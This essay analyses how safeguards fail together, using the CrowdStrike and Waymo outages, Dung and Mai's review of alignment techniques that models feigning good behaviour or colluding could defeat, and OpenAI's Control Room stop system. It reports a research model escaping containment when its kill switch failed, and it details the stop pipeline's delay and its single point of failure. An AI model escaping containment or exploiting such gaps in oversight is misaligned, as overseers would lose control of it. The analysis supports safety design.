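If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1 time in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone makes both fail 1 time in 1,000. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time, and these separate failures coincide about 0.008% of the time. Both safeguards therefore fail about 1 time in 925, roughly eleven times as often as if they were independent. A single safeguard would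 fail 1 time in 100, so the second is still well worth having.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause | All fail, if a hundredth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 5,050 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 9,900 |

When a tenth of safeguard failures have a shared cause, adding a third safeguard to the first two gives almost no extra protection. Removing most of the causes that the first two share makes them fail together less than a fifth as often.

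The extra safeguard does harm only if people trust it too much, a problem Sagan called overcompensation. A developer who believed the figure of one in 10,000 might take on a hundred times as much risky work as it would with one safeguard, and would then have almost eleven times as many failures.

One safeguard can also protect many systems. If 1,000 systems each have their own safeguard, with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, about ten fail each year, and the number rarely passes 20. If they all rely on a single safeguard with the same 1% chance, all 1,000 fail together in about one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. The average is still ten failures a year. The failure doesn't have to spread from one system to the next, as it does in a power-grid cascade.

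Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. A hospital whose computers go down can send patients to its neighbours, but not if their computers are down too. If harm grows as the number of simultaneous failures to the power 1.5, the separate safeguards lead to about 10 units of harm a year and the shared one to an average of 316. The shared safeguard would have to be about 32 times as reliable to make up for this. This is possible, because a company that maintains one safeguard for everyone can afford to build it better.

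A spare copy may not help if the same event can disable both it and the original. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage in which maintenance on a database made both of its read-only copies fail at the same time. At the outage's peak, 75% of ChatGPT requests failed.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's security software installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This part starts early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs, and it can stop malicious processes and keep malware off the disk. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

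The company also sends out files of patterns that describe new attack techniques, so that sensors can recognise them without a change to the program itself. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces how one of these files caused the outage:

1. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
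2. The tests, and the first few pattern files that customers received, had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that did require the 21st value. An automatic validator approved it, because the validator also assumed that the sensor would supply 21.
4. The sensors tried to read a value that wasn't there, and the computers crashed.

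CrowdStrike sent out the release at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024). Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again.

Two common-cause failures happened here. The computers failed together because they received the same file, and they received it because several checks had failed together. CrowdStrike had run manual tests, automated tests, a stress test and the validator, and earlier files had worked in real use. None of these five checks involved a pattern that needed the 21st value. A hundred more test cases with a wildcard in that place would also have missed the fault.

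The computers would not have crashed without the security software, so this is a clear case of a control causing a large failure. Whether customers would have been better off without the software depends on how much damage it prevents, which is hard to measure because nobody sees what a blocked attack would have done.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This precaution normally prevents a car from entering a junction when it shouldn't. Waymo introduced it early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

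On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic lights were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending remote workers far more requests for confirmation than usual, and the workers fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

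Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve the car, which had sometimes parked out of the way.

Requests for confirmation therefore caused some of the trouble, but not all 1,593 long stops. That total also includes stops for traffic jams, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary delays, and the filing doesn't give the number of cars that were waiting for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

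A simple queue with invented numbers shows why the trouble came on so quickly. If remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and 8 arrive, a car seldom waits long. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 12 minutes. Any team with a fixed capacity will fall behind in this way once requests arrive faster than it can answer them. A single car's request adds little to the load, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars ask at once.

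The backlog also made it harder to deal with stalled cars. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services too, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At the same hearing, a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some of the taxis blocked one another, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, suggests that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately.

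Waymo responded partly by loosening the control. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and make fewer requests. The company also added an alert for sudden surges in requests. Both changes seem sensible, though it will take more large power cuts to show whether more decisive cars also make more mistakes at dark junctions.

### What the two failures have in common

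| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Waymo, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the systems shared | A file of attack patterns | A team of remote workers |
| What it normally prevents | Malware and break-ins | Cars entering junctions wrongly |
| Trigger | A fault in the safeguard | A surge in demand for the safeguard |
| Recorded scale | 8.5 million devices | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more |
| Recovery | About 99% of sensors online after ten days | Most of the service back the next day |

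The scales of the two failures aren't comparable, since a stalled car can block a fire engine and a crashed computer may be a spare laptop or part of an airport. The failures also differ in how hard they were to foresee. CrowdStrike's mismatch was a mistake that one good test would have exposed. Waymo's failure didn't require any component to malfunction, because each car followed a rule that made sense for one car.

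Both cases support the strong claim in a limited sense, because in each the control caused a large failure that would not otherwise have happened in that form. Neither shows that the control increased total harm. The Waymo case is closer to the control of advanced AI, because a person was checking an automated system's decisions, whereas CrowdStrike's software was protecting computers from attackers.

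A system's most visible failure can be a poor guide to its overall safety. In its account of the power cut, Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety, though it gives no crash rate there. Suppose its cars had 20 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. A flaw shared by the whole fleet would then have to cause another 80 injury crashes to cancel the advantage.

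Such flaws exist. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into construction zones. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. It was the second such halt that year.

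If one self-driving car ignores traffic cones, every car running the same software may do so too, while one human driver's mistake reveals little about other drivers. But shared software also makes it possible to take every car off the freeway at once and later correct them all. When this happened, it inconvenienced passengers, including those in cities where no regulator had ordered a halt.

### Which alignment techniques could fail together

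Methods for training AI systems to behave well may share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine which methods are likely to fail under the same conditions.

They considered seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a more capable model.
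- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

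They then listed seven conditions that could defeat a technique, and judged each of the 49 combinations of technique and condition. The table lists those they marked as vulnerable. They were unsure about three others: whether debate would cost too much, and whether extreme capabilities or collusion would defeat Scientist AI.

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification |
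| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early on to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misconduct | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
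| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Lessons from training carry over dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The main overlap is among the three techniques that fit most easily into current training: human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three, so a developer that combines them gets less protection than three independent layers would give. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two techniques have mostly different weaknesses. But both are vulnerable to the last condition, and nobody has shown that debate works in practice on the most capable models.

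Dung and Mai judged from published research, rather than measured, whether each technique had a non-negligible chance of failing, and they call the result highly exploratory. Their discussion is also inconsistent with their table in places. For example, the table shows no problem with feigned good behaviour or collusion for iterated amplification, but in the discussion they say it may be prone to both.

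A shared condition is also not enough to determine how often techniques would fail together. If models feign good behaviour in 5% of cases, and two techniques each fail independently in a fifth of those cases and never otherwise, each fails 1% of the time overall. Both fail together once in 500 cases, twenty times as often as if their failures were independent across all cases. With other figures, the overlap could be trivial or almost total. Wong and colleagues found that AI judges kept out of training lost accuracy along with the judge used in training, and measurements of this kind could supply the figures needed.

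Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which they regard as promising additions because these work so differently from the seven techniques. A sandbox, for instance, doesn't depend on whether people can judge a model's answers. So the overlaps they found are a reason to combine training with containment, but they aren't evidence that any of the seven techniques makes failures worse.

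### Central systems for stopping models

Some safeguards are centralized by design. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains that a monitor, itself a model, examines another model's reasoning and actions. If the monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

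A faster stop can greatly limit the damage. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that when a research model gained internet access in September 2026, an expected automatic shutdown didn't happen, and a person stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent copying 1,000 records a minute would copy 150,000 in that time, but fewer than 600 in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone orders the stop, so if staff first spend half an hour deciding whether an alarm is false, the agent would copy another 30,000.

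Control Room is also a single point of failure. If it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. Because it covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, one fault could stop them all, including safety research. That would be expensive, but a stopped research job doesn't normally endanger anyone.

The more dangerous fault is when Control Room appears to work but approves jobs it should stop. Refusing requests during a breakdown doesn't protect against this, because nothing appears broken. CrowdStrike's validator failed this way when it ran normally but gave the wrong result. Still, a faulty central stop is worse than none only if people have come to depend on it, for instance by removing the separate ways to stop each job.

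Developers can make other parts of their systems less dependent on one another. OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to release updates in stages. CrowdStrike now tries each new pattern file on a small group of machines, watches for problems, and then sends it to larger groups. If it had sent the July file to only 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now also lets customers choose when and where to install these files.

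Releasing updates in stages delays protection against new attacks. Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash every machine that installs it. Trying each update on a few machines first spares the rest that risk, but leaves them without the new protection during the trial. When a successful attack does as much damage as a crash, the delay is worthwhile only if a machine's chance of being successfully attacked during the trial is below one in 10,000. A company facing a fast-spreading attack might reasonably skip some stages.

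Designers also have to decide what a system should do when a check is unavailable. OpenAI's research jobs stop, which is probably right. Waymo's cars also stopped, which was a problem because a stationary car in a junction obstructs everyone else. A car that received no answer within a minute could instead treat the junction as a four-way stop, or pull over where there is room. Either rule would sometimes be wrong, and the first gives up the protection the confirmation was meant to provide. An alert for surges in demand, like the one Waymo added, lets staff withdraw cars before the queue grows, though some of those withdrawals will be unnecessary.

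Varied safeguards protect against faults that nobody has foreseen. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS don't use the file that caused the July crashes, so they kept working. But an organisation that runs two kinds of system has to maintain both and train staff on both. The drawbacks may be greater in AI, since Dung and Mai expect the techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses, such as Scientist AI, to produce less capable systems or to cost much more.

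Variety also makes small failures more common. If an organisation protects all its computers with one product that has a 1% chance of failing in a year, it has a 1% chance of losing everything. If it divides them equally between two independent products with the same failure rate, the chance of losing everything in the same year falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to about 2%.
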